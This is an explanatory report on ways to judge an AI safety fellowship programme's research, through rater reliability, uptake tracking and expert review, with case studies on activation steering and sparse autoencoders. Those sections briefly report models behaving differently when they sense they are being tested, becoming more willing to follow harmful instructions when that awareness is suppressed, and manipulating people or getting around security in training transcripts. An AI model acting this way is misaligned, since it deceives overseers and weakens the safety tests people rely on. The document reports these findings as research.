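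### How far supervisors agree

The value of a second rater depends on how often two qualified people disagree about the same person. For ordinary jobs, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt's *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) gives an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees' overall performance. If the ratings follow a bell curve, two supervisors would put a random pair of employees in the same order about two times out of three, compared with half the time if they were guessing.

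Supervisors agree with their own earlier ratings more than they agree with each other. Asking the same mentor twice could therefore make a rating look more reliable than it is, because the mentor would probably repeat the same personal bias.

If the correlation between two raters is r, the standard formula for the reliability of the average of k raters is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.52, two raters give a reliability of about 0.68 and three give about 0.76. The second rater raises reliability by about twice as much as the third, so a programme with little senior time should probably get two ratings for everyone before seeking any third ratings.

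Shen (2014) defends the disputed 0.52 figure by listing earlier estimates from 0.45 to 0.60. More recent estimates are higher. The average rose to 0.65 when researchers counted only pairs of raters who both directly supervised the employee. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) analysed 132 independent samples in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*. They found 0.68 for non-managerial jobs and advised against using one average for every kind of work. MATS mentors are direct supervisors, which favours the higher figures, but they have only ten weeks with each fellow, and people disagree more about the quality of research than about the quality of most routine work. A figure near 0.5 seems a reasonable guess until someone measures the reliability of mentors' ratings.

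MATS may already be able to measure how far raters agree, because some fellows received evaluations from more than one person. MATS averaged these evaluations, but it could compare them before averaging. The comparison would also help explain why applications predict mentors' scores so poorly. MATS attributes this to things that happen after admission, such as the project and the fit with the mentor, but some of the unexplained variation probably comes from inconsistency between mentors.

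It is less clear who the second rater should be. According to *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, Scullen, Mount and Goff concluded in 2000 that the rater's position, such as boss, peer or subordinate, mattered much less than the individual rater, the quality being rated or random error. The later paper, as its title suggests, argues that position does matter. If Scullen and his colleagues were right, a research manager could give a second opinion about as well as another mentor could. If the later paper is right, the manager sees a different side of the fellow, and the two ratings should be reported separately. Research managers may also lack the background to judge the science. In winter 2023-24, 40% of the mentors who worked with one suggested that their manager could have more research experience.

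### Scores that hardly move

Average composites changed little over four cohorts, even though MATS grew and changed how it selected fellows.

| Cohort | Average composite | Share scoring 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 7.52 | 40% |

MATS calls the scores "remarkably stable" and suggests that keeping quality steady while expanding is itself an improvement. That may be right, since a programme that admits more people normally has to accept some weaker ones unless its applicants are also getting better.

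But mentors may also be grading against their expectations. A mentor who has supervised five good fellows will probably compare the sixth with them. If each cohort is better than the last, expectations rise too and the average can stay near 7.3 indefinitely. If cohorts get slightly worse, expectations can fall and the average can again stay the same. The scores therefore give little support to the suggestion that the quality of applicants limits how good a cohort can be more than the selection process does.

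The scores may not even be flat across cohorts. The share of fellows scoring 8 or higher rose from 25% in cohort 8.0 to 40% in 9.0, above the "25–35%" in the written summary. If all the scores were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty. But they aren't independent, because fellows with the same mentor share a grader, and a few generous new mentors could explain part of the rise. The averages also depend on how the composite is calculated. The report on the coding test gives averages of 6.98 to 7.10 for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, so its figure for 7.0 is at least 0.24 lower than the one in the table. That discrepancy is two-thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest cohorts.

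The people giving the scores have changed too. In an online argument over whether fellows were getting better or worse, a critic pointed out that ratings could rise just because more mentors were looking for machine learning skill. MATS broadly agreed, replying that more and more mentors care mainly about a fellow's ability to carry out research and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, a change it considered good. But an 8 from a mentor who wants a fast experimenter measures something different from an 8 from a mentor who wants an original thinker.

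The critic also asked for ratings broken down by mentor. These would make it possible to compare only returning mentors' scores, which would remove the effect of new raters. Ten of the 15 mentors in summer 2023 had taken part in the previous cohort. Returning mentors' expectations could still rise, so MATS could also keep a few reports from an early cohort and have mentors score them every year alongside new ones. If mentors gave the old reports lower marks each time, their standards would be rising.

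### What employers know

An employer can observe an alumnus for years, usually on work that the original mentor did not choose. A manager with a large team also scores many people by the same standard, though the manager knows each of them less well than a mentor knows a single fellow. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that some managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people reporting to them and that one at Anthropic had 18.

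MATS's published evidence about hiring doesn't include employers' ratings of the alumni they hired. In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them in hiring rounds. Of those who answered, 49% credited better research or technical skills and 38% credited career capital that employers could recognise. MATS also interviewed 31 research leads and hiring managers about the kinds of people they needed. A programme could collect ratings by asking each manager, a year after an alumnus started, how the alumnus's research compared with that of others who joined the team at about the same time. The manager should also name the alumnus's best piece of work, so that someone else could check the judgement.

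Without such ratings, the job offer may be the best available record of what employers think. An employer commits far more by making an offer than a mentor does by giving a high score. Kidd estimated that a junior software engineer at a leading AI company might earn about $350,000 a year, and managers must also spend time on every new hire. He said that hiring managers have money and a clear need for staff, but that most candidates fall below their bar. An offer from such a team means that people who understand the work, with their own project at risk, interviewed this person several times and preferred hiring them to leaving the post empty. An offer is especially persuasive when it comes from the fellow's former mentor, who has already seen how they work. On this view, a placement at a demanding employer deserves much more weight than a placement rate gives it.

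Employers, however, judge fit for a particular post. Kidd divides researchers into "connectors", who open up new research directions, "iterators", who advance existing ones through experiments, and "amplifiers", who help teams grow. He said that hiring mostly favours iterators, that organisations of about 10 to 30 staff most want amplifiers, and that hardly anyone advertises for connectors. Someone with an original theory of how AI systems acquire goals might therefore get fewer offers than a capable project manager. Employers also rely on references, often from the fellow's mentor, so an offer partly reflects the mentor's rating.

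Placement rates also depend on the number of vacancies. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, was doubling. A cohort that finishes during such an expansion will find jobs more easily than an equally good one that finishes during a hiring freeze. Kidd estimated that the field as a whole was growing by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70%. If this continues, newcomers will face more competition for each job, and placement rates could fall even if their research improves.

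A list of job offers also doesn't show whether alumni without offers never applied or were rejected by every employer. Many may never have applied, since Kidd recommends staying in academia as a strong option for many people, and others start their own organisations.

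## The case for tracking who uses the work

Research meant to reduce a risk does so only if someone acts on it. For example, a test for deception in AI models makes nobody safer until a developer runs it, and a proposed rule has no effect until an official acts on it. Tracking who uses the work is therefore a more direct way to measure whether a safety programme achieves its purpose than counting papers or asking mentors about the work. It can also identify useful governance papers that citation counts miss.

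Using a method also takes more work than citing it. A researcher can add a citation in a minute and loses little if the cited paper is wrong. A team that builds a method into its safety tests may spend weeks on it, and has a good chance of noticing if it doesn't work. Employers take a similar risk when they hire an alumnus, but that risk depends on work the person hasn't done yet.

### Five levels of use

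| Level | What the user does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Passing citation | Mentions the work | The sentence that cites it |
| Reuse | Runs the code or data in a new project | The borrowed files or software, and what they were for |
| Replication or extension | Repeats the study, or tries the method on a new model or problem | The new study's methods and results, whether good or bad |
| Safety testing | Tests a developer's model with it | A passage in the developer's safety report, ideally confirmed by a tester |
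| Standard or policy | Writes it into a rule or guideline | The text, plus drafts or a statement from someone who wrote it |

Uses lower in the table generally take more commitment from the user, but they do not necessarily show that the work is better. A team that tries and fails to replicate a study has used it more seriously than a team that borrows its dataset. An evaluator should therefore record how each use turned out instead of adding up the uses. Otherwise a paper with five failed replications would score five times as high as a paper with one successful replication.

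Claims about policy influence need the most checking because they are the easiest to inflate. A standard with 200 references may cite a paper only as background. An evaluator who claims that the paper influenced the standard should be able to point to a clause that would have been different without it.

### How to trace a use

Evaluators can find most replications and extensions of a paper by sorting the passages that cite it. The best place to look is the methods section of a citing paper, where authors describe what they ran, while introductions contain many passing mentions.

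Code searches can find users who never wrote a paper. Public repositories show who has copied a project, and many list the software they depend on. But people often copy a project without ever running it, and a programmer may rewrite a simple method from scratch, which leaves no link to the original.

The main public source for safety testing is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran. An evaluator should search for the technique as well as the paper's title. One heading in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, for example, is "Inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness", which describes a purpose but doesn't name a method. In a case like this, the evaluator has to read the section and follow its references.

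Finally, the evaluator can ask users what they used, what they would have used instead, whether the result changed a decision and whether they would use it again. The second question matters most, because a system card can describe a method that saved an afternoon in the same way as one that had no substitute. It would also help not to mention the training programme, so that users don't feel they are writing a reference for a friend.

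### Impact case studies

The most developed model for this kind of evidence is the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. Universities first submitted impact case studies to it in 2014, and in the 2021 round these made up 25% of the overall result. The REF defines impact as an effect, change or benefit beyond academia, so use by other academics doesn't count.

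A case study in 2021 could run to five pages. The university listed up to six pieces of underlying research, explained who had benefited and how, and gave up to ten sources that could corroborate its claims, such as a clinical guideline or a letter from a company. The university had to show that the research made a distinct and material contribution to the impact, and the research had to reach at least two stars out of four for quality. Panels of academics and outside users of research then graded the impact for reach and significance.

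The quality threshold is worth copying because it stops a university from claiming credit for the wide use of bad research. The expense is harder to accept. RAND Europe estimated that universities spent about £55 million on the impact part of the 2014 round, with a median of about £7,500 per case study. At that price, case studies for all of MATS's roughly 220 publications would cost about £1.65 million, and ten would cost about £75,000.

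Universities choose which cases to submit, so the results mainly reflect their best work. A programme whose value rests on a few projects could reasonably do the same if it reports how many projects it chose from. Universities also had much longer for their research to have an effect, since the 2021 round accepted research from as far back as 2000.

### Contrastive activation addition

*Nina Panickssery*, MATS's profile of the former fellow, says that her paper on steering language models came "as a result of MATS". Another MATS page lists four of the paper's six authors as fellows. The paper's acknowledgements also thank the MATS team, so the evidence for the claim doesn't come only from MATS.

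While a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, fed a model pairs of prompts that asked the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer. One answer showed a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other showed its opposite. They used hundreds of pairs to calculate a "steering vector":

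v = average of (activations with the behaviour − activations without it)

Adding v to the model's activations as it writes should push it towards the behaviour, and subtracting v should push it away. For example, when a user proposed eating only dessert, the model called this a great idea with the flattery vector added and recommended a balanced diet with the vector subtracted.

The team tested seven behaviours. In a model with 13 billion parameters, adding the vector for hallucination raised the average probability of a hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. The method did worse on flattery, where adding the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60 when it should have raised it. Alex Turner, a coauthor, wrote in a post that the method generalised better than finetuning (further training on examples) and only slightly reduced general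 ability.

Other researchers soon extended the method. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied it to refusals in models of three sizes, including a 70-billion-parameter model that the original evaluation left out. It cites the original as "Rimsky et al.", using Panickssery's earlier surname, so a search under her current name could miss the citation. Tibrewal's *Activation Steering for Model Interpretability* describes a class project in which four students tried the method on a newer model and used it to improve reasoning.

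Two MATS fellows and a coauthor (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy) wrote in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* that the effects of steering vectors can be hard to anticipate, and they developed a way to measure them. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that using a related steering technique to strengthen a model's refusals made the model harder to trick but lowered its scores on several ordinary benchmarks, even when the requests were safe. The vectors in that study came from a different source, but the result is a reason to recheck the 2023 claim that steering does little harm to general ability.

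Anthropic has since used steering in safety testing. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along internal features related to evaluations before its release. Anthropic ran similar tests on Claude Opus 4.6, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model might be more likely to help with misuse in real life than its tests suggested, but also offered a more innocent explanation.

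Programmes hope for this kind of use, because it changed how a developer read its own safety tests. It also resembles the 2023 paper's suggestion that steering could bring out bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss. But Turner and others had steered models with a single pair of prompts before Panickssery and her colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs, so Anthropic might have run the same tests without their paper. Until someone at Anthropic says what the team drew on, an evaluator should record the use of steering as confirmed and this paper's contribution as unconfirmed.

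### Sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) lists MATS as one of Hoagy Cunningham's affiliations and says the programme "greatly helped". Cunningham is the only one of the five authors whom MATS lists as a fellow.

The paper addresses the problem that a single unit inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One possible reason is that models represent more concepts than they have units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of "features", using only a few at a time. Its training minimises

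reconstruction error + α × (total strength of the features used)

where a larger α makes it use fewer features. Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing a person can name. One of the features in the paper responded only to apostrophes, and removing it made the model less likely to predict the "s" that often follows.

To score a feature, the team had one language model describe it and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The features scored higher than several alternatives, although the advantage nearly vanished in the model's last layer. The reconstructions also lost information. When the team replaced one layer's activations with them, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The team still hoped the work would be a step towards a complete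 list of a model's features, which could guarantee that the model would not deceive people.

Other groups took up sparse autoencoders quickly, but it is hard to say how much this paper contributed. It built on earlier work by its coauthor Lee Sharkey and others. Anthropic published similar research in October 2023, the month after the preprint, and in May 2024 it reported features from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's use of sparse autoencoders today may build mainly on its own research. Finding the paper's citations also takes some care, because the conference version, by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), has a different first author. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), for example, cites it under Huben's name.

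In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the training data. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,850 of a different kind. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier applied directly to the model's activations, was nearly perfect. A detector using one sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training data, and one using about 20 features did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

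The team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It didn't abandon them, because they had helped it find flaws in its own dataset. It considered its result too weak to justify the change by itself, and relied partly on negative results from other groups. One such paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), found that they had no consistent advantage over simple methods when training probes under difficult conditions.

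In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raised a more basic challenge. It tested autoencoders in which either the feature directions or the patterns of activity were constrained to random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing a model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. The conference version also reports a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. Cunningham and colleagues had also compared their features with random directions, and their features did better, but the later baselines are much harder to beat. High interpretability scores, the main evidence in 2023, now look like weak evidence that the features are real.

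In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February 2026, Anthropic says it experimented with the features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises a later card, for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes an automated system that flagged training transcripts with unusually active features. The system found cases in which the model manipulated people or got around security. In another case, a feature linked to guilt became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

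An evaluator who judged the 2023 paper by its uptake would have reached a different verdict at each of these dates.

| Date of the evaluation | Newest evidence | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Features score better than the alternatives, and Anthropic reports similar results | A promising method |
| Mid-2024 | A top conference has accepted the paper, and Anthropic has found features in a large model | The start of a major line of research |
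| Mid-2025 | Simple probes do better at a practical task, and Google DeepMind has cut back | Influential, but probably overrated |
| Autumn 2026 | Partly random versions score almost as well, while Anthropic uses the features in safety work | Useful for exploring a model, doubtful as an account of how it works |

The findings in the last row conflict less than they appear to. A feature that is a poor guide to a model's true concepts can still help a person find a transcript worth reading, because the person can then check the transcript. But a guarantee based on a complete list of features would require those features to match the model's true concepts, and hopes for that have largely been disappointed.

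MATS fellows also produced some of the criticism. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* came out of Neel Nanda's MATS stream, where its two lead authors did the work, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. MATS also lists three fellows as coauthors, with Sharkey, of a paper arguing that the features are neither complete nor the most basic units. It is probably a good sign about the programme that its fellows test and correct each other's work.

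### New organisations

Some alumni start organisations to pursue a line of research. This form of uptake demands a lot, since founders, staff and funders may commit years to the same agenda. In the 2024 MATS survey, several alumni mentioned founding research organisations, and one wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS." Ryan Kidd has attributed the statement to Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Kidd also quoted Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside a model during training. Hoogland thought that something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

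Both are founders' own accounts, and neither founder could observe what would have happened without MATS. Hobbhahn's statement also doesn't specify what MATS contributed. If he developed Apollo's first research ideas there, Apollo counts as uptake of research done in the programme. If he mainly met colleagues and funders, MATS deserves credit for the introductions, but Apollo's existence is weak evidence about the research MATS fellows did. An evaluator could separately ask the other founders and an early funder what MATS contributed, and compare their answers with the first grant proposal.

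The evaluator should also check what happens after an alumnus founds an organisation. An archived MATS page describes an alumnus who founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and later moved to the AI Futures Project. Founding an organisation shows that some people thought an idea was worth pursuing, but the organisation's later work and the use others make of it are better evidence that they were right. Credit can also overlap here. Sharkey gave Apollo as his affiliation on the sparse autoencoder paper, so an evaluator who credits MATS with both the paper and the organisation shouldn't count the paper again among Apollo's results.

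### Access, other aims and mistakes

Whether other people use a method depends partly on whom its author knows. The steering paper lists three authors affiliated with Anthropic, so Anthropic's staff very likely knew about the method. An equally good technique from someone without such contacts might go unused for years. As with citations, an evaluator can list uses by people close to the author separately, but this doesn't correct for good methods that nobody tried because their authors were unknown.

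People whose aims have nothing to do with safety can also use the work, just as they can cite it. The students in Tibrewal's project wanted a model that reasoned better, which some safety researchers would consider a harm. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites papers that use sparse autoencoders to improve search and to filter training data. Panickssery and her colleagues themselves warned that steering could make a model's output more harmful. The evaluator therefore has to record what each use was for.

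The most serious objection, which applies to citations too, is that a mistaken result can spread widely before anyone tests it properly. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes work by researchers who had hoped that sparse autoencoders would do well. They write that promising results repeatedly tricked them at first, and that the improvements disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. Many teams that adopted the method probably never looked that hard. Their adoption shows that they believed in the method, but this is weaker evidence than it seems if they all believed in it for the same reason.

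Defenders of uptake can reply that a reader can examine each documented use and ask what the user was trying to do, whether a simpler tool would have worked as well, and what changed as a result. The Google DeepMind study answers all three questions. For the monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview's training, a reader would want to know how many of the same episodes another model would have found just by reading the transcripts. This is a good reply to the worries about mistakes and unrelated aims, provided the evaluator examines the uses instead of counting them. The evaluator must also understand the method well enough to know what the simpler tool would be.

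## The case for expert review of the work

Someone who knows a method that well could also judge the research directly, without waiting for anyone to use it. A specialist reading a paper can notice that the test questions also appeared in the training data, or that the experiment has little to do with the danger described in the introduction. Often nobody else has read the work carefully enough for such problems to show up in its citations or use.

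A panel of experts can also judge work that few people see, such as a policy memo, a failed experiment or an unpublished report, as soon as it is finished. If the evaluator removes the names, a mentor's fame affects the verdict less. Ryan Kidd's idea of a panel to assess what MATS fellows have produced by the end of the programme would have these advantages.

Academics have long argued for judging research by reading it rather than by counting publications or citations. DORA's *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment*, which grew out of a 2012 meeting of journal editors and publishers, mainly argues against judging individual scientists by the Journal Impact Factor, a measure of the average citations a journal's articles receive. It asks funders and employers to make clear that a paper's content matters much more than publication metrics or the journal's name, especially to early-career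 researchers, who include most alumni of training programmes. More than 25,000 people and organisations have signed it, according to DORA.

*The Leiden Manifesto* (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) argues that numbers should support expert assessment and never replace it. It calls reading and judging a researcher's work "much more appropriate than relying on one number". One of its examples is Australia, which in the 1990s funded universities' research largely by the number of papers they published. Researchers published more, but in less-cited journals.

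Both documents support some use of metrics. DORA recommends metrics for individual articles, and Hicks and colleagues think metrics can help correct bias in peer review. Both are statements of principle, and neither tests whether experts judge research accurately. Experts' accuracy depends a good deal on how the evaluator collects their judgements.

### Scoring against a rubric

The simplest method is to have several specialists score each paper against the same rubric, a written description of what each score means. The evaluator writes and finalises the rubric before anyone opens a paper. Hicks and colleagues recommend indicators that relate clearly to a programme's goals, so a rubric for AI safety needs a criterion that ordinary conferences don't use.

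| Criterion | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | An error undermines the main result | The result probably holds, but an obvious check is missing | The result survives every check the reviewer can think of |
| Originality | Repeats known work | Applies a known method to a new case | Would surprise specialists |
| Usefulness for safety | No plausible way to reduce risk | Could help if several further steps succeed | A developer or regulator could act on it now |

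Next, the evaluator removes names and affiliations and mixes in similar papers by people who never attended the programme, because an average score of 3.4 means little without a comparison. Each paper then goes to specialists with no stake in it, who score it and give their reasons before seeing one another's scores. If each reviewer scores a dozen papers, the evaluator can also estimate how strict each one is, which is hard to do with mentors who rate only one fellow.

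Averaging the scores can hide a serious error that only one reviewer caught. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 5, 4 and 1 for soundness. The average of 3.3 makes the paper look decent. But if the third reviewer gave it a 1 because the test questions were in the training data, and the others missed this, the right score is 1. Averaging works well for differences in taste, but whether a paper contains an error is a matter of fact. The reviewers should therefore discuss any claim of a serious error after scoring, and the evaluator should keep both the original and the revised scores.

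The evaluator shouldn't average across the criteria either. A paper that scores 5 for usefulness and 1 for soundness would get a respectable 3, even though acting on its result could do harm.

### Comparing papers in pairs

Two reviewers who disagree about what deserves a 4 may still agree about which of two papers is better. In a paired comparison, the reviewer reads both and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a scale by giving each paper i a strength qᵢ, so that

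P(i beats j) = qᵢ / (qᵢ + qⱼ)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the evaluator can set one paper's strength to 1. Here are invented results for three papers.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 8 of 12 |
| B against C | B wins 9 of 12 |
| A against C | A wins 12 of 14 |

A beats B two-thirds of the time, so A is twice as strong as B. B beats C three-quarters of the time, so B is three times as strong as C. If C has a strength of 1, B has 3 and A has 6. The formula then gives A a 6/7 probability of beating C, which matches the last row. Real results won't fit exactly, so the evaluator would use software to find the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. If C had usually beaten A, no set of strengths would have fitted well, possibly because the reviewers were judging different qualities in different pairs.

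The strengths measure how often reviewers prefer one piece of work to another, not how much more valuable it is. If A has a strength of 6 and B has a strength of 3, reviewers prefer A two times out of three, but A may reduce risk only slightly more than B. If every reviewer thought A was slightly better, A would win every time and the formula would make its strength infinitely higher than B's.

Sixty papers form 1,770 pairs, but reviewers need to judge only some of these pairs, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the papers. Most of the effort goes into reading, and a reviewer who has read ten papers can compare all 45 pairs among them without reading any more.

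### Asking how much better

If a few papers account for most of a programme's value, an evaluator needs to know how much more valuable they are than the rest. A direct way to find out is to ask experts how many times more valuable one piece of work is than another.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) tried this with six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, ranging from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time, and they estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other.

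To combine a person's answers, Sempere followed each chain of comparisons from a work to a chosen reference work and multiplied the ratios along it. In his example, one chain leads from a work called B to the reference through two other works, with ratios of 3, 2 and 10, so it puts B at 60. Another chain gives 20 and a direct comparison gives 25. He then took the geometric mean:

(60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31

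The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable one work was than another. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 130,000), while Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6 (about 4 trillion). Researchers' own answers were also inconsistent. Misha Yagudin's ratios along one chain of comparisons made one work 400 times as valuable as another, but he chose 33 when he compared the two directly. Leech paid particular attention to consistency, yet one of his ratios was 10 by one set of comparisons and 50,000 by another.

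Some participants were unsure what "value" meant, and the range of works made the task unusually hard. Multiplying a few rough guesses can also produce a huge ratio. One commenter defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a wiki stub and a well-known book by estimating that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, covered a topic 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Sixty papers by alumni of one programme would probably differ much less. Even so, the exercise suggests that experts' rankings deserve more trust than their estimates of how many times more valuable one work is than another.

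Six months later, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) added a second method and a discussion. Six researchers who knew something about AI safety estimated the relative value of nine grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), judged by the difference each grant had made. They first used the app, then a "tree" that compared similar grants with each other and then with a larger unit, a year of work by the safety researcher Paul Christiano. In many cases, the 90% ranges that one researcher gave for the same grant using the two methods did not overlap, which surprised Sempere.

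The group then talked for an hour and estimated again, and this time the ranges mostly overlapped. But overlap can be a weak test of agreement. For one grant, one researcher's range was 48 to 90 and another's was 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost anything. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, since the participants may have learned from one another or given in to social pressure. He suggests having a separate group estimate the same grants independently. The exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including his own time.

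For important decisions, Sempere prefers to spell out how a project might reduce risk and estimate each step. He tried this for a research group at Oxford that studies the politics of AI. He guessed a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it would be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that, if it were, DeepMind would build it. He also guessed that the group's work raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He reported a 0.081% reduction in existential risk, but his numbers multiply to 0.162%. When he replaced them with ranges and lowered his guess about the last step, he got 0.52%.

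The estimate is fragile, but a reader can find the error and dispute each step. A bare claim that one grant was worth 3.3 times another gives the reader much less to check.

### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned models that turn such judgements into a common unit for training programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines a quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, as a year of full-time work by a research scientist who is at peak productivity, has average ability for the machine learning community and works in the present. The scientist's topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model. The model adjusts other kinds of work up or down:

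QARYs per person = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) m(t) dt, from year 0 to year 60

Here s is a weight for the type of researcher and a is the person's ability. Within the integral, h is the amount of research they do, r is the relevance of the topic, p is their productivity compared with their peak, d is a discount for later work, and m is the probability that they are still in AI. The programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

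In a simple example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, and any who do would work on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the programme, they would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. With no other adjustments, each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

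The weights can change the result far more than anything the students do. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that a trigger activates in a model, is weighted as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. In one comparison case, a scientist with ten times the average ability spends a year on trojans. That year starts at 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs, and discounting and productivity reduce it to 84.

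CAIS based the default values on practitioner surveys and its staff's expertise, and judged for itself which topics were relevant. The post calls the assumptions first-pass guesses and says most came second-hand "following a short moment of thought". It also acknowledges that a programme's estimated impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of relevance.

Readers asked where the numbers came from. One commenter defended valuing an average scientist at about ten times an average new PhD, partly on the grounds that the scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. But scientists have had more years to collect citations, so the comparison partly measures age. This defence also bases an expert judgement on citation counts, which expert review was supposed to improve on. Another reader checked the public code, found every ability setting equal to one, and asked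 where the tenfold figure for ability came from.

Because of the researcher weights, QARYs also partly measure job placement. At equal ability and relevance, one year of a professor's work counts as much as a hundred years of an engineer's, whatever either discovers. QARYs may help a funder plan a programme, but once its alumni have written papers, a panel could judge those papers instead of guessing at ability and relevance.

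### Expert judgement already in use

MATS relies on outside experts to choose its mentors. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to be mentors. MATS invited about 30 advisers to assess them, and 12 were available. The advisers rated applicants from 1 to 10 and could state their confidence and any conflicts of interest. The median applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also chose some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research, partly because it suspected its advisers might share some biases.

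Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, made up 28% of applicants but 18% of those accepted. Those working on oversight and control made up 21% of applicants and 29% of those accepted. The interpretability applicants may have been weaker, or the advisers may have preferred other topics. Half of the advisers worked on interpretability, so a lack of specialists probably doesn't explain the gap.

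MATS at first kept the advisers' names private so they could be frank. A commenter objected that outsiders couldn't audit the process from summary statistics, and MATS later named ten of the twelve. A panel for alumni research could also publish its reviewers' names without revealing who gave which score.

The rubric for fellows' research plans has changed between cohorts, so MATS doesn't compare raw scores from different years. Keeping a few questions the same every year would make some comparison possible with little effort. Even then, a plan's score doesn't measure whether the experiments worked.

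Each winter, the forum LessWrong holds a review in which members nominate posts from the previous calendar year, write reviews of them and vote. Each extra vote for the same post uses up more of a member's points than the last, so members have to decide which posts they feel most strongly about. The delay gives readers time to see whether an idea held up, and the review covers informal work that is never submitted to conferences. But the voters know who wrote each post, and many of them aren't specialists in its subject, so a popular writer may have an advantage over an obscure one with a better result.

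### Two committees, same papers

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014, the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 39%.

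The two committees disagreed on 26% of the papers, but most of their agreement was on papers to reject. One committee accepted 44 papers and the other accepted 43, and each rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted.

The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23% of them. Again, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with different reviewers. The organisers' analysis suggested that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. This is a problem for anyone who wants to identify the two or three best papers from a programme, because reviewers who can separate good papers from bad ones may still be close to guessing when choosing among the good ones.

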